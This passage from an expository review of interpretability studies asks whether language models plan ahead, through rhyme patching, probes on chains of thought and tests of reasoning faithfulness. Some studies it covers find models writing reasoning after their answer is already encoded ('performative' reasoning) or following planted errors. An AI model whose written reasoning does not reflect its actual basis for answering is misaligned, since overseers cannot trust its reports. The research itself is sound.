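They then tested whether the model uses this information with activation patching, the same kind of swap between runs that Hanna and Ameisen tried on the story animals. In one pair, they ran a model on a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They put a state from the "fear" run into the same position in the "fright" run and checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear". One patched line ended "someone would appear". They used five such pairs and sampled 20 completions for each. For the results in the table, they replaced the states in every layer at one position and measured the share of lines that took the new rhyme.

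| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of 14 models with a clear effect at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the effect at the last word fell sharply around layer 30, while the effect at the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Information about the rhyme seems to move from the last word to the line break. They traced much of this movement to five attention heads. When they passed only those heads' information about the new word to the line break, the rhyme changed 57% of the time, about 90% of the peak effect.

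In the other models, the line break held information about the rhyme that the models didn't appear to use. Ma and Rui note that this information may be there simply because the network attends to the previous word.

Maar and colleagues found much the same pattern. They could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They describe all the models as planning, whereas Ma and Rui describe most of theirs as relying on the rhyme word throughout. On this point, the two groups agree about what happens in the models, so their disagreement is mainly about terminology.

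Even the result for Gemma 3 27B leaves the content of the state uncertain. It could mean "end this line with the sound of 'fear'", which would be directive content about the future even though it doesn't specify the word. It could also be a copy of how "fear" sounds, which the network uses only when it needs a rhyme. Ma and Rui counted rhymes and did not test whether the earlier words led up to them, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Inserting a word that doesn't rhyme, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "green", is a better test of whether the position can hold a particular word.

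### Programs that plan and programs that improvise

Code avoids some of this difficulty, since a later token often doesn't have to match anything in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in 60 short Python problems that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B could solve. They used a sparse autoencoder, a helper network that splits activity into features much as a transcoder does. A feature counted as planning for a later token if it met two criteria:

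1. The later token is among those the feature most strongly promotes.
2. Suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

The analysis excluded later tokens that already appeared in the prompt. By these criteria, the model planned on 13 problems and improvised on 11, and the other 36 received neither label.

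In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. As the model was about to write a comma inside the sorting command, a feature was already promoting the "1" it would need several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1".

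But once the model has closed the bracket, the "1" no longer fits. Any feature that helped produce the comma could remove the "1" in this way, so the second criterion is easy to meet. The first criterion is supposed to prevent such false positives, but Nainani and colleagues report that some features passed even though only one of their ten most promoted tokens was relevant.

Another of their examples is harder to accept. The model was writing a formula for tetrahedral numbers, which contains the factor (*n* + 2), and they trace the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. Judging by its position, "find" comes right after the standard opening "Write a function to" and before the words that name the task. A hidden state can't depend on later words, so if the task's name comes later, the state at "find" would be the same for any prompt that begins "Write a function to find" and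 couldn't represent the "2" in this formula.

Comparing the chat model with the base model gives better evidence. The base model solved all 11 problems on which the chat model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the chat model planned. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model wrote a wrong formula, and its features promoted both the "2" and a minus sign from the wrong version. Suppressing the features for the minus sign made it write the correct formula. Disrupting the model at random would rarely correct a program, so these features probably influenced which formula it wrote.

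### Why the verdicts differ

The studies changed different states by different means, and they also set different standards for planning.

| Study | Where it changed the states | How it changed them | What it took as evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Line break after the first line | Suppressed or inserted directions for single words | A new last word and new words leading up to it |
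| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the prompt or of the first line | Rescaled transcoder features | A later word, and earlier words that make room for it |
| Maar and colleagues | Last word, line break or question mark | Added the difference between two averages | A new rhyme or answer, and earlier words that fit it |
| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break | Copied a state from another prompt | A new rhyme when the state at the line break changes |
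| Nainani and colleagues | Positions that contribute to the next token | Suppressed groups of features | Loss of the later token, with changes on the way to it |

Maar and colleagues call planning universal in part because they count effects at the last word, where every model they tested shows one. If only effects at the line break counted, the same rhyming behaviour would qualify as planning in only a few models. Hanna and Ameisen add a different requirement, that the new words make the new rhyme more likely than the old words did. Gemma 2 2B is a small model, so its improvised couplet is weak evidence about whether Haiku plans.

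The evidence for forward planning is stronger than the evidence for backward planning. Several methods can change a later word by intervening at an earlier position, but the best-controlled cases of backward planning involve an article or verb just before the planned word. The rabbit couplet suggests backward planning across most of a line, but no follow-up study clearly shows that open models do this regularly.

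### Words a model is ready to say

A 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a different method to find directions for words. For each layer, it measures how a small change in a hidden state affects the final-layer states at the same position and all later ones, then averages these effects across a thousand prompts. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that tends to make the model produce that token, either immediately or later.

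In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby" throughout the text, the model answered "Rugby". This shows that the active direction determined the answer, but they measured it immediately before the answer, so it isn't evidence that the model plans far ahead.

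Another experiment found an effect over a longer stretch of text. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and they inserted the direction for "lightning" while it processed the user's message. The model later named lightning as the thought it detected, without having written the word earlier in its reply. Across many concepts, it named the inserted one in most trials. An earlier state can therefore control a later word without making the model write it immediately. This fits the definition of forward planning, but the model didn't form the state on its own, and the result covers only the reported word, not the words leading up to it.

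A model can also be ready to say a word without planning to write it. While Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the same method picked out "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. These words describe the model's progress, and nothing suggests that it planned to write them.

### States a model would never enter

An intervention can change the output by putting the network into a state that ordinary text would never produce. Multiplying a feature by 7 or −3 may do this. When Hanna and Ameisen steered too strongly, models sometimes wrote the target word where it made no sense, or wrote only that word. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for a minus sign in one program, the minus sign disappeared, as their criteria required, but so did the rest of the solution, leaving nonsense. They labelled such cases "can't say".

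Activation patching uses states that the network has produced, but in a combination that wouldn't normally occur. The text contains "fright", while one state comes from a run on text containing "fear". To check whether general disruption could explain the new rhyme, Ma and Rui replaced the state at the last word with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather. Neither replacement produced the new rhyme, so the effect depends on the content of the inserted state. They acknowledge that the state at the line break may influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it, and that the model may otherwise rely on something else.

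Removing a state that the model formed by itself is better evidence on this point, provided the output stays coherent. Suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku and setting "accountant" to zero in Qwen3 both have this advantage.

Failed interventions are also hard to interpret, because a network can carry the same information along several routes. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui saw no effect when they replaced the output of a single attention head, and almost none when they replaced the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word. Replacing five heads changed the rhyme 46% of the time. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen say that their rule for identifying rhyme features finds only some of them, so their steering may have left part of the original rhyme in place.

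### From rhymes to reasoning

Chains of thought differ from rhymes and articles. A couplet's form determines roughly where the important word will come and how it has to sound before the model has written any of the line. Nothing comparable indicates in advance that Mia will have 33 pens left. The model has to calculate that number, and it can write down the intermediate result, 48, and use it in later steps. A model that writes out its intermediate steps may have less need to encode later steps in its hidden states.

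The Qwen3 models can reason in text before they answer, but Hanna and Ameisen told them not to when completing the couplets and the sentences about dogs. This made sense because they were looking for planning that a model doesn't write down, but it means their results don't show what the same models do in the middle of a long solution.

The mechanism a model uses to plan rhymes may not work in other tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen similarly conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with common tasks. Reasoning models train on a lot of arithmetic and code, so they might have learned to plan in those tasks, but probably with different circuits from those used for rhymes.

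Hanna and Ameisen say that Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters perform too poorly on complex planning tasks to be useful for studying them. With a more capable model, researchers could adapt the test to Mia's problem. They could look for a state that represents 33 before the model writes "4 × 12", replace it with one for 35, and see whether the model changes its steps to reach 35. If it still wrote "48 − 15 = 33", that would be evidence that the state was not guiding the calculation.

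## How far ahead hidden states look during a chain of thought

Researchers can swap 33 for 35 inside a model only once a hidden state carries the answer, so it would help to know when that first happens. It may not happen until the model has written the last step of the calculation. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such states throughout the chain of thought and concluded that models have a "myopic" horizon, meaning that their hidden states mostly support the next small step. Other work from the same year reports that a model's answer is often settled before it writes any reasoning. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come mostly from different kinds of question.

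### The Tele-Lens probe

Xu and colleagues call their probe Tele-Lens. It takes the hidden state *h* at one token and one layer and transforms it so that the model's own output layer can turn the result into a prediction:

*h*′ = GELU((*h* + *e*(δ)) *A*) *B*

P = softmax(*h*′ *L*)

The matrix *A* compresses the state from 5,120 numbers to 256 in the larger of the two models studied, and *B* expands it again. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. *L* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for tokens. The researchers kept *L* fixed, so training changed only *A*, *B* and *e*. The vector *e*(δ) specifies how many tokens ahead the probe should predict.

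They trained a separate probe for each layer and each of three targets:

1. Later tokens, up to the eighth after the current one.
2. The total length of the reasoning. For this target, a layer that outputs a single number replaces *L*.
3. The answer the model eventually gave. The probe doesn't need *e* here, because the answer has no fixed distance from the current token.

The answer probe needs a short list of possible answers, so every task had one. Three of the 12 tasks use generated problems. In Parity, the model determines whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a string. In Cycle, it determines whether a route connects two points in a list of arrows, and in Subsum, it finds the last digit of the largest sum of non-neighbouring numbers in a list. Five tasks involve mathematics or logic (GSM8K, MATH, AIME, MuSR and Zebra). GPT-4.1 supplied wrong options for the mathematics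 problems to make them multiple-choice. The other four tasks depend more on knowledge and reading: CSQA on common sense, MMLU on 57 academic and professional subjects, QuALITY on stories, and GPQA on expert-level science.

The two models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained on these 12 tasks by reinforcement learning, starting from a Qwen2.5 model with no built-in reasoning mode. The smaller model's chains of thought averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B. They treat the smaller model as an upper bound on how far ahead a model can look, since a model that has practised a task should be able to look further ahead in it.

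### Counting sevens

One example task is to decide whether the string 72717 contains an even or odd number of 7s. The trained model works through such strings digit by digit, keeps a running count and then reports the result. The whole string is in the prompt, so the correct answer (three 7s, odd) is fixed before the model writes anything. If the hidden states encoded the final answer from the start, a probe could score 100% from the first token, except on the roughly 2% of strings the model gets wrong.

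When the model had one digit left to count, the Tele-Lens probe gave the eventual answer an average probability of 51%, about the same as a coin toss. Right after the last digit, the average was 97%. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 51% to 94% at the same point. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues write that the answer appears only after "the relevant local computation is done".

A flat line at 50% might suggest that the states contain nothing useful until the end. However, a state with a perfect running count could produce the same line. Suppose *n* digits remain and each is a 7 with probability *p*, independently of the others. The running count is already odd or even, and the final count will match it if the remaining digits contain an even number of 7s. To find the chance of that, give each remaining digit the value −1 if it is a 7 and +1 if it isn't. Each value averages 1 − 2*p*,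 so the product of all *n* averages (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ. The product is +1 when the number of 7s is even and −1 when it is odd, which means that this average equals the chance of "even" minus the chance of "odd". The two chances add up to 1, so the better guess is right with probability

(1 + |1 − 2*p*|ⁿ) / 2.

The table applies this to 72717. The percentages are averages over all strings of this length.

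| Digits counted | Running count | Digits left | Running count only, *p* = 0.5 | Running count only, *p* = 0.1 | Full look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 50% | 66% | 100% |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 72 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| 727 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 82% | 100% |
| 7271 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 72717 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If all ten digits were equally common, *p* would be 0.1 and a running count would be a strong predictor of the answer near the end. A probability of only 51% with one digit left would then suggest that the probe couldn't even recover the count. If *p* is close to 0.5, the count does not help predict the answer until the last digit.

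Xu and colleagues describe their strings as random, with 5 to 100 digits and a target digit chosen from 1, 2, 7 and 8, but they don't give *p*. Their two printed examples suggest that it was far above 0.1, because the target digit fills 18 of 41 places in one and 9 of 14 in the other. If *p* were 18/41, predictions from a running count would score 56% with one digit left and 51% with two. The flat line is therefore roughly what we should expect from a model that keeps count perfectly and doesn't look ahead.

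If a hidden state had taken even one extra digit into account, the score would have risen one digit sooner, and it didn't. The answer may have been there in a form that Tele-Lens can't read, but the model couldn't use it either, since Qwen3-32B was right 47% of the time when it had to answer Parity questions without reasoning.

### Knowing the procedure without the outcome

From its first token, a model could represent the procedure it will follow without representing the outcome. For example, it could represent "count the 7s, then report whether the number is even" without representing "odd". A volunteer counting ballots likewise knows from the start that she will count the whole stack and announce the total, but she doesn't yet know the total. Both the procedure and the outcome would be future-directed content.

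The answer probe tests only for the outcome, so it can't show whether a model is "myopic" about its procedure. On Parity, the probe found no outcome represented before the counting was over, but a model that had represented its whole procedure from the start would have produced the same result. Similarly, in Mia's problem, a state for "multiply, then subtract" could guide the solution from the first word even if nothing represented 33 until the subtraction.

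The other two targets are more closely related to procedure. For later tokens, Xu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five. For the trained model, the probe was correct more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy then fell, especially on MMLU and GPQA, but it stayed higher further ahead on Parity and Cycle, where the solutions follow a fixed pattern. Accuracy was much lower throughout for Qwen3-32B.

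These scores are a poor measure of whether a model represents its procedure. Someone who reads "27. v346 → v131" in a solution to Cycle can tell that the next line will begin with "28", so part of the success on patterned text may come from the visible text alone. Failures are also ambiguous, because a model samples its chain of thought and later tokens depend partly on random draws that no earlier state could contain. And "count, then report" doesn't specify any particular token, so a state that encodes it might not help predict the sixth or seventh word ahead. A more direct test would train the probe to predict the kind of step that comes next at each position, such as a subtraction or a check. Sen Sharma and colleagues' vectors for the next job in a program are closer to this than anything in Tele-Lens.

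On most tasks, the reasoning length that the probe predicted from the first tokens had a weak or unstable correlation with the real length. Parity and Subsum were exceptions, but Xu and colleagues discount them because longer strings lead to longer solutions and the string's length is available from the input. Predictions were unreliable on Cycle, where the reasoning length depends on the number of arrows between the two points, which the model can determine only by following them.

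Discounting Parity for this reason may be too strict. If a model is about to go through 41 digits one by one, a state that encodes the length of that count encodes something about the procedure. But the probe could not distinguish this state from one that only records the size of the prompt. On Cycle, the length is an outcome of the search, so failing to predict it doesn't show whether the model represented "follow the arrows until you reach the target".

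### Questions that need little reasoning

On the four easier tasks, which rely on knowledge and reading, the answer probe's accuracy rose soon after the start of the chain of thought, but it stayed flat on the tasks that need many explicit steps.

Xu and colleagues used this signal to decide when a model could skip its reasoning. After the model had written five tokens, they checked how Tele-Lens spread its probability over the 20 possible answer tokens. If nearly all of it fell on one answer, they stopped the chain of thought and had the model answer immediately. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B lost only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy on average. The table shows how well the model did on six tasks with and without reasoning, and how often this rule skipped the reasoning.

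| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 47% | 81% | 0% |
| Cycle | 45% | 97% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 49% | 98% | 0% |
| GPQA | 43% | 64% | 1% |
| MMLU | 79% | 91% | 12% |
| CSQA | 78% | 82% | 16% |

The early signal appears mostly where the model could have answered well without any reasoning. Xu and colleagues call it a "gist" that comes from pattern matching. Even the best early probe did worse than the model's immediate answers, which they take as strong evidence that the signal doesn't come from a precise plan.

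That step is open to question because an immediate answer draws on every layer and every position in the prompt, while Tele-Lens reads one state in one layer. It could therefore score lower than the model even if the model had fully worked out its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes on single tokens performed near chance at predicting the final answer from arbitrary points in a chain of thought, but probes that learned which positions to attend to, and pooled the states there, succeeded on the same task. Tele-Lens is not linear and did pick up a signal on some tasks, but its scores may well understate the information available to the model across all positions.

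### Reasoning after the answer is readable

Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared three ways to predict the final answer partway through a chain of thought. The first was the pooling probe. The second, forced answering, cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately. For the third, they gave the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the reasoning had already indicated an answer.

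On MMLU questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the text reader's and the probe's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. They call the MMLU pattern "performative" reasoning, because the model writes as if it were still working out an answer that its internal states already encode.

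This shows that reasoning text can lag behind the hidden states, but not that the states contain more than a capable reader could get from the question. The text reader was told to reply "N/A" unless the reasoning so far pointed to an answer, so that it wouldn't solve the problem itself. Without this instruction, it would probably have got many MMLU questions right without reading any of the reasoning.

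On MMLU, probes could read the answer earlier in the chain of thought in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1. In the versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters, probe accuracy stayed flat for much of the chain and rose late. Both models in the Tele-Lens study fall within this range, so larger models may encode answers to knowledge questions earlier than either of them, however much training the smaller one had.

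Forced answering gives similar results in small models. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off Qwen3-4B's reasoning after every sentence and made it answer each time. Averaged over all tasks, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. About half of the multiple-choice answers changed at least once, while the choice of which software tool to use hardly ever did.

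"Decide early" is a strong description of this. We can identify the last change of answer only by reading the rest of the text, and when that change happened, the model might still have changed its answer again. Someone who adds up a bill and checks it twice will usually end with the first total, but the checks weren't an explanation of a decision. Forced answering also makes the model do something new. If Qwen3-4B answers "C" when interrupted, it was able to produce "C" at that point, but its state before the interruption may not have represented a later "C".

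Datta and colleagues used simple rules to stop the reasoning early, which saved about 500 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by 2%. With pooling probes, Boppana and colleagues saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond for similar accuracy, so harder questions seem to need much more of the reasoning. They also found that backtracking and sudden insights in the text occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so these passages probably reflect genuine reasoning.

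Neither study shows that an early state causes the final answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this for a different outcome, whether a reasoning model will call a tool. A linear probe could predict the choice with high confidence before the model began to respond, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning tokens. When the researchers steered the model's activations along the direction for this choice, the choice reversed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

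This is better evidence of directive content than an early answer to an exam question, because the state helps bring about the action. The wide range means the direction had little influence in some settings. Choosing to use a tool also doesn't require a long calculation, so a model can do it as soon as it has read the request, whereas reporting the parity of 41 digits requires counting them first.

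### Predicting whether the answer will be right

Hidden states may also indicate early whether a solution will succeed. Studies usually report AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen correct solution a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the probe scores every correct solution above every incorrect one.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning step predicted whether the solution would succeed with an AUROC of 0.787, which was 98% of what a probe achieved with the whole solution. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.686. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's scores for successful and failed solutions were furthest apart at the first step. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the solution went on, which looks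 more like a record of accumulating mistakes than foresight. The paper's subtitle describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal, so it could have descriptive content at most.

As with Dong and colleagues' probes for correctness, the signal may only reflect how hard the question is, and the evidence is mixed. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balanced its questions for difficulty and still found a signal within the first few tokens. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. Once its baseline included question difficulty, early hidden states added little to comparisons between solutions to different questions, but they could still be used to distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

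Comparing attempts at the same question is the better control, because the prompt is identical and only what the model has written since then can differ. But the probe may be detecting a mistake the model has already made. If one attempt at Mia's problem starts with "First add 12 and 4", its hidden states may encode that something has gone wrong, which predicts a wrong answer but is information about the past. Even a state that does represent "this will end well" needn't represent what the answer will be, in this case 33.

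The signal also tends to strengthen near the answer. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) studied a small DeepSeek model's intermediate answers to MATH problems. Probes could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it, and they were most accurate just before it appeared. Xu and colleagues used Tele-Lens to estimate whether a solution was right. The five positions where Tele-Lens was most confident about the answer gave an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best measure averaged over the whole text. Those positions were mostly near the end.

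### What fits into one forward pass

The architecture could explain why the results of long calculations appear so late. Qwen3-32B always has 64 layers, so a longer prompt doesn't let one forward pass carry out a longer series of dependent steps. Xu and colleagues cite several theoretical papers on this limit, including one by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal from 2023. Broadly, the theory is that some problems need more consecutive steps as they grow, so a network with a fixed number of layers must fail on large enough cases unless it can write down intermediate results and read them back.

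Such theorems concern problems that grow without limit, so they don't show how many steps a real network can manage in a question of ordinary size. Parity also isn't a clear example of something a transformer cannot do in one pass. Attention can gather information from all the digits at once, so a count doesn't have to proceed digit by digit, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer by hand that computes parity. The difficulty seems to be in learning it. Changing a single digit to or from 7 reverses the answer, and Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin have argued that training has trouble finding functions this sensitive to their input.

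*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps models can learn to carry out without writing them down. The task uses a star graph, in which several paths of equal length lead away from a central point. For example, two paths might be A–B–C–D and A–E–F–G. The prompt lists the connections, the starting point A and the target G, and the model has to name the first point after A on the path to G. The answer is E, but nothing near A distinguishes E from B, so the model has to trace the path back from G to F to E before it writes its first token.

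Each model trained on paths of only one length and received feedback only on its final answer, so it got no credit for tracing half the path. A model passed at a given length if it beat guessing by a statistically significant margin for at least one number of paths. This criterion is lenient, which makes the results more striking.

| Model | Longest path it learned without writing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters), trained from scratch | 3 steps |
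| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with further training on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, from examples in the prompt, with reasoning switched off | 7 steps |

The GPT-5.4 figure is a lower bound because outsiders can't train that model. The enormous increase in size from the small transformer to GPT-4o added only two steps. The larger size helped much more with the number of paths, as the small transformer failed when there were ten.

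The method was harder to learn than to use. Large models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could solve paths of up to eight. On paths that were too long for them, they mostly named a later point on the correct path instead of the first one, as if they had worked back from the target and stopped too soon. Models trained to write out the backward search solved 20-step paths after only 20 training updates.

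According to *The Depth Ceiling*, training that rewards only the final result gives a weak signal for discovering long procedures that a model carries out without writing down the steps, although the architecture permits longer ones than models learn this way. The paper cites earlier work in which small transformers learned to look ahead at least 15 steps because their training mixed short paths with long ones, which let them extend a method that already worked. A developer who trained a model on such a mix, deliberately or not, could therefore increase the number of steps it can look ahead without writing them down.

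These experiments put a limit on how much of an outcome a model is likely to have worked out before it writes anything, but they don't show what its states represent. F and G are both in the prompt, and the model never writes either in its answer, so tracing back from G is a calculation on text it has already read. Mia's problem takes only two steps, which all the models in the table can easily compute in advance, at least on star graphs, so an early state for 33 is quite possible. An early state for the answer is much less likely when the solution takes thirty dependent steps.

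### Before and after the reasoning

A model that can't work out a long route in advance might still have a rough idea of it, and reasoning could change what its hidden states encode. Arghal and colleagues studied this using GPT-OSS-20B as an agent that sees a text map of a grid with walls and a goal, and chooses one move at a time (up, down, left or right). They trained probes on its hidden states just before it started to reason and just after it finished.

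One kind of probe was used to reconstruct the map square by square, and its accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. Another predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so its prediction for one move couldn't inform the next. The table gives the share of routes for which this second probe correctly predicted every move up to a given step.

| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
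|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The first five | 7.3% | Lower than before | 0.1% |

For up to four moves, predictions were better after reasoning. From five moves on, they were better before reasoning, with 5.0% correct for six moves and 3.8% for seven. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the hidden states away from the wider layout and longer routes and towards the next move. This fits the Tele-Lens view that hidden states serve the next step, except that some information about the longer route seems to be present at the beginning and then fade.

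But the evidence for those longer routes is weak. The test set contained 300 routes, so 7.3% is about 22 routes and 3.8% is about 11. Random guessing is a low baseline, because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line. A probe that identified the first move and repeated it would sometimes get all five moves right without any information about a plan. The agent also moves one step at a time, so its fifth move may depend on reasoning it hasn't done yet.

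The probe probably also misses information. After reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B gives its chosen move a probability close to 100%, but the probe identified that move only two-thirds of the time. A drop in a probe's accuracy may therefore mean that the network now encodes the information in a form the probe is worse at decoding. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the map.

The decoded maps were related to the agent's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe reconstructed, so many mistakes may come from an imprecise representation of where things are. But swapping in hidden states from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else had no effect on the moves when it was done in a single layer at the probed positions. The swap worked only when it replaced all layers at once, either at the map's tokens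 or at the token immediately before the move.

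## Plans written in the reasoning text

A model can write a plan for a long solution that it hasn't worked out in advance. For example, a model asked to prove that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*² might begin with "I will try induction first". This sentence clearly refers to later steps, in which the model would prove the claim for *n* = 1 and then show that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. It is less clear what writing the sentence does for the model.

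The sentence may report a plan the model already had, in which case the hidden states represented induction before the model began writing the sentence.

A sentence in the reasoning text that says the proof will use induction may be an instruction. In that case, nothing had determined the method before the model wrote the sentence, and the model then writes an induction proof because it attends to that sentence at later positions.

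Alternatively, the model may announce a method only because people often do so when they write out proofs. In that case, the proof would be the same without the announcement.

### Deleting, swapping and rewriting the sentence

Each reading predicts something different when researchers change the sentence and let the model continue.

| | Delete the sentence | Swap it for "I will try contradiction first" | Have the model write it anew 100 times |
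|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The model still uses induction and may announce it again | The model returns to induction, perhaps after an objection | Nearly every version names induction |
| Instruction | The choice of method is open again | The model attempts a proof by contradiction | Versions may name different methods, and each proof uses the one named |
| Copied phrase | The proof stays the same | The proof stays the same | Versions may name different methods, but the proofs don't follow them |

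A plan already encoded in the model's earlier states should survive the deletion, because those states stay the same. But the test is informative only if the problem has more than one workable method. If induction is the only sensible approach, the model will probably use it whatever it has written.

The readings can also be true together. A model might start out slightly more likely to use induction, write that plan down as a result, and then follow it because it is in the text.

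### A plan that begins as text

If the sentence works as an instruction, writing it can create a plan. Suppose that after "I will try", the model gives "induction" a probability of 60% and "contradiction" 40% (invented figures), and the sampling step draws "induction". Before the draw, no hidden state could have represented which method the model would use, since nothing had determined it. Afterwards, every forward pass can use the word. If the proof then proceeds by induction, the plan is held in the written sentence and in the keys and values the network computes from it.

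*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* offers a related explanation for why early hidden states predict later tokens poorly. The text a model has already written makes it more certain about what should follow, so its plan becomes more definite as it writes.

In the draft essay *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner compares language models to inner speech. The essay starts from a disagreement between two psychologists about why young children talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought such talk was an immature attempt at communication that children grow out of. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later turned into silent inner speech. For instance, a child learning to tie her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which helps her keep the movements in order before she can do so unaided.

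Buckner also draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who lists six ways language helps a thinker. One is that it coordinates plans and reduces how much the thinker has to work out in the moment. Buckner suggests that a language model's own output could likewise serve as a memory for planning. His examples include Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. When someone asked it to move all the blocks into mismatching bowls, its language model wrote a goal, such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl, and then wrote one step at a time. Other modules added sentences about whether each step had worked. When a block turned out too heavy, the model wrote a new intermediate goal, to find a lighter one.

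Buckner, writing about language models as parts of larger systems, doubts that a language model alone has stable plans. A chatbot may reply angrily to a user's insult, but the anger disappears if someone deletes the insult from the prompt. He is referring to models like GPT-3 and acknowledges that newer ones may differ.

An obvious objection to this is that the model is only conditioning on text. Its output depends on everything that comes before, including typing errors, so if a sentence counts as a plan because later tokens depend on it, a typing error does too. *Position* (2025) objects more broadly that researchers treat intermediate tokens as thoughts and then assume that text which reads like good reasoning must be connected to the solution.

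I think the reply is that conditioning is how a written plan works, just as reading is how a shopping list works.

A model can fulfil the sentence "I will try induction first" with any of several proofs that have few words in common. A typing error differs because it may change the rest of a solution, but nothing in the solution can fulfil it. If editing the sentence to name a different method makes the model use that method, the sentence comes close to meeting Ward's conditions for a directive representation.

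The objection still has some force. If a model switches methods without comment when its written plan is altered, it seems to be following whatever plan is in the text. A mathematician who had chosen induction would notice that someone had changed her notes.

### Cutting the reasoning short and planting mistakes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early series of experiments on whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer at all. The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, which averaged only four sentences each. In one test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. In another, they planted a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there.

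In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. It followed the altered reasoning even though the correct figure was still in the question.

In the truncation test, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On logic questions, it raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra.

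Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in the reasoning of newer models. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly. They changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

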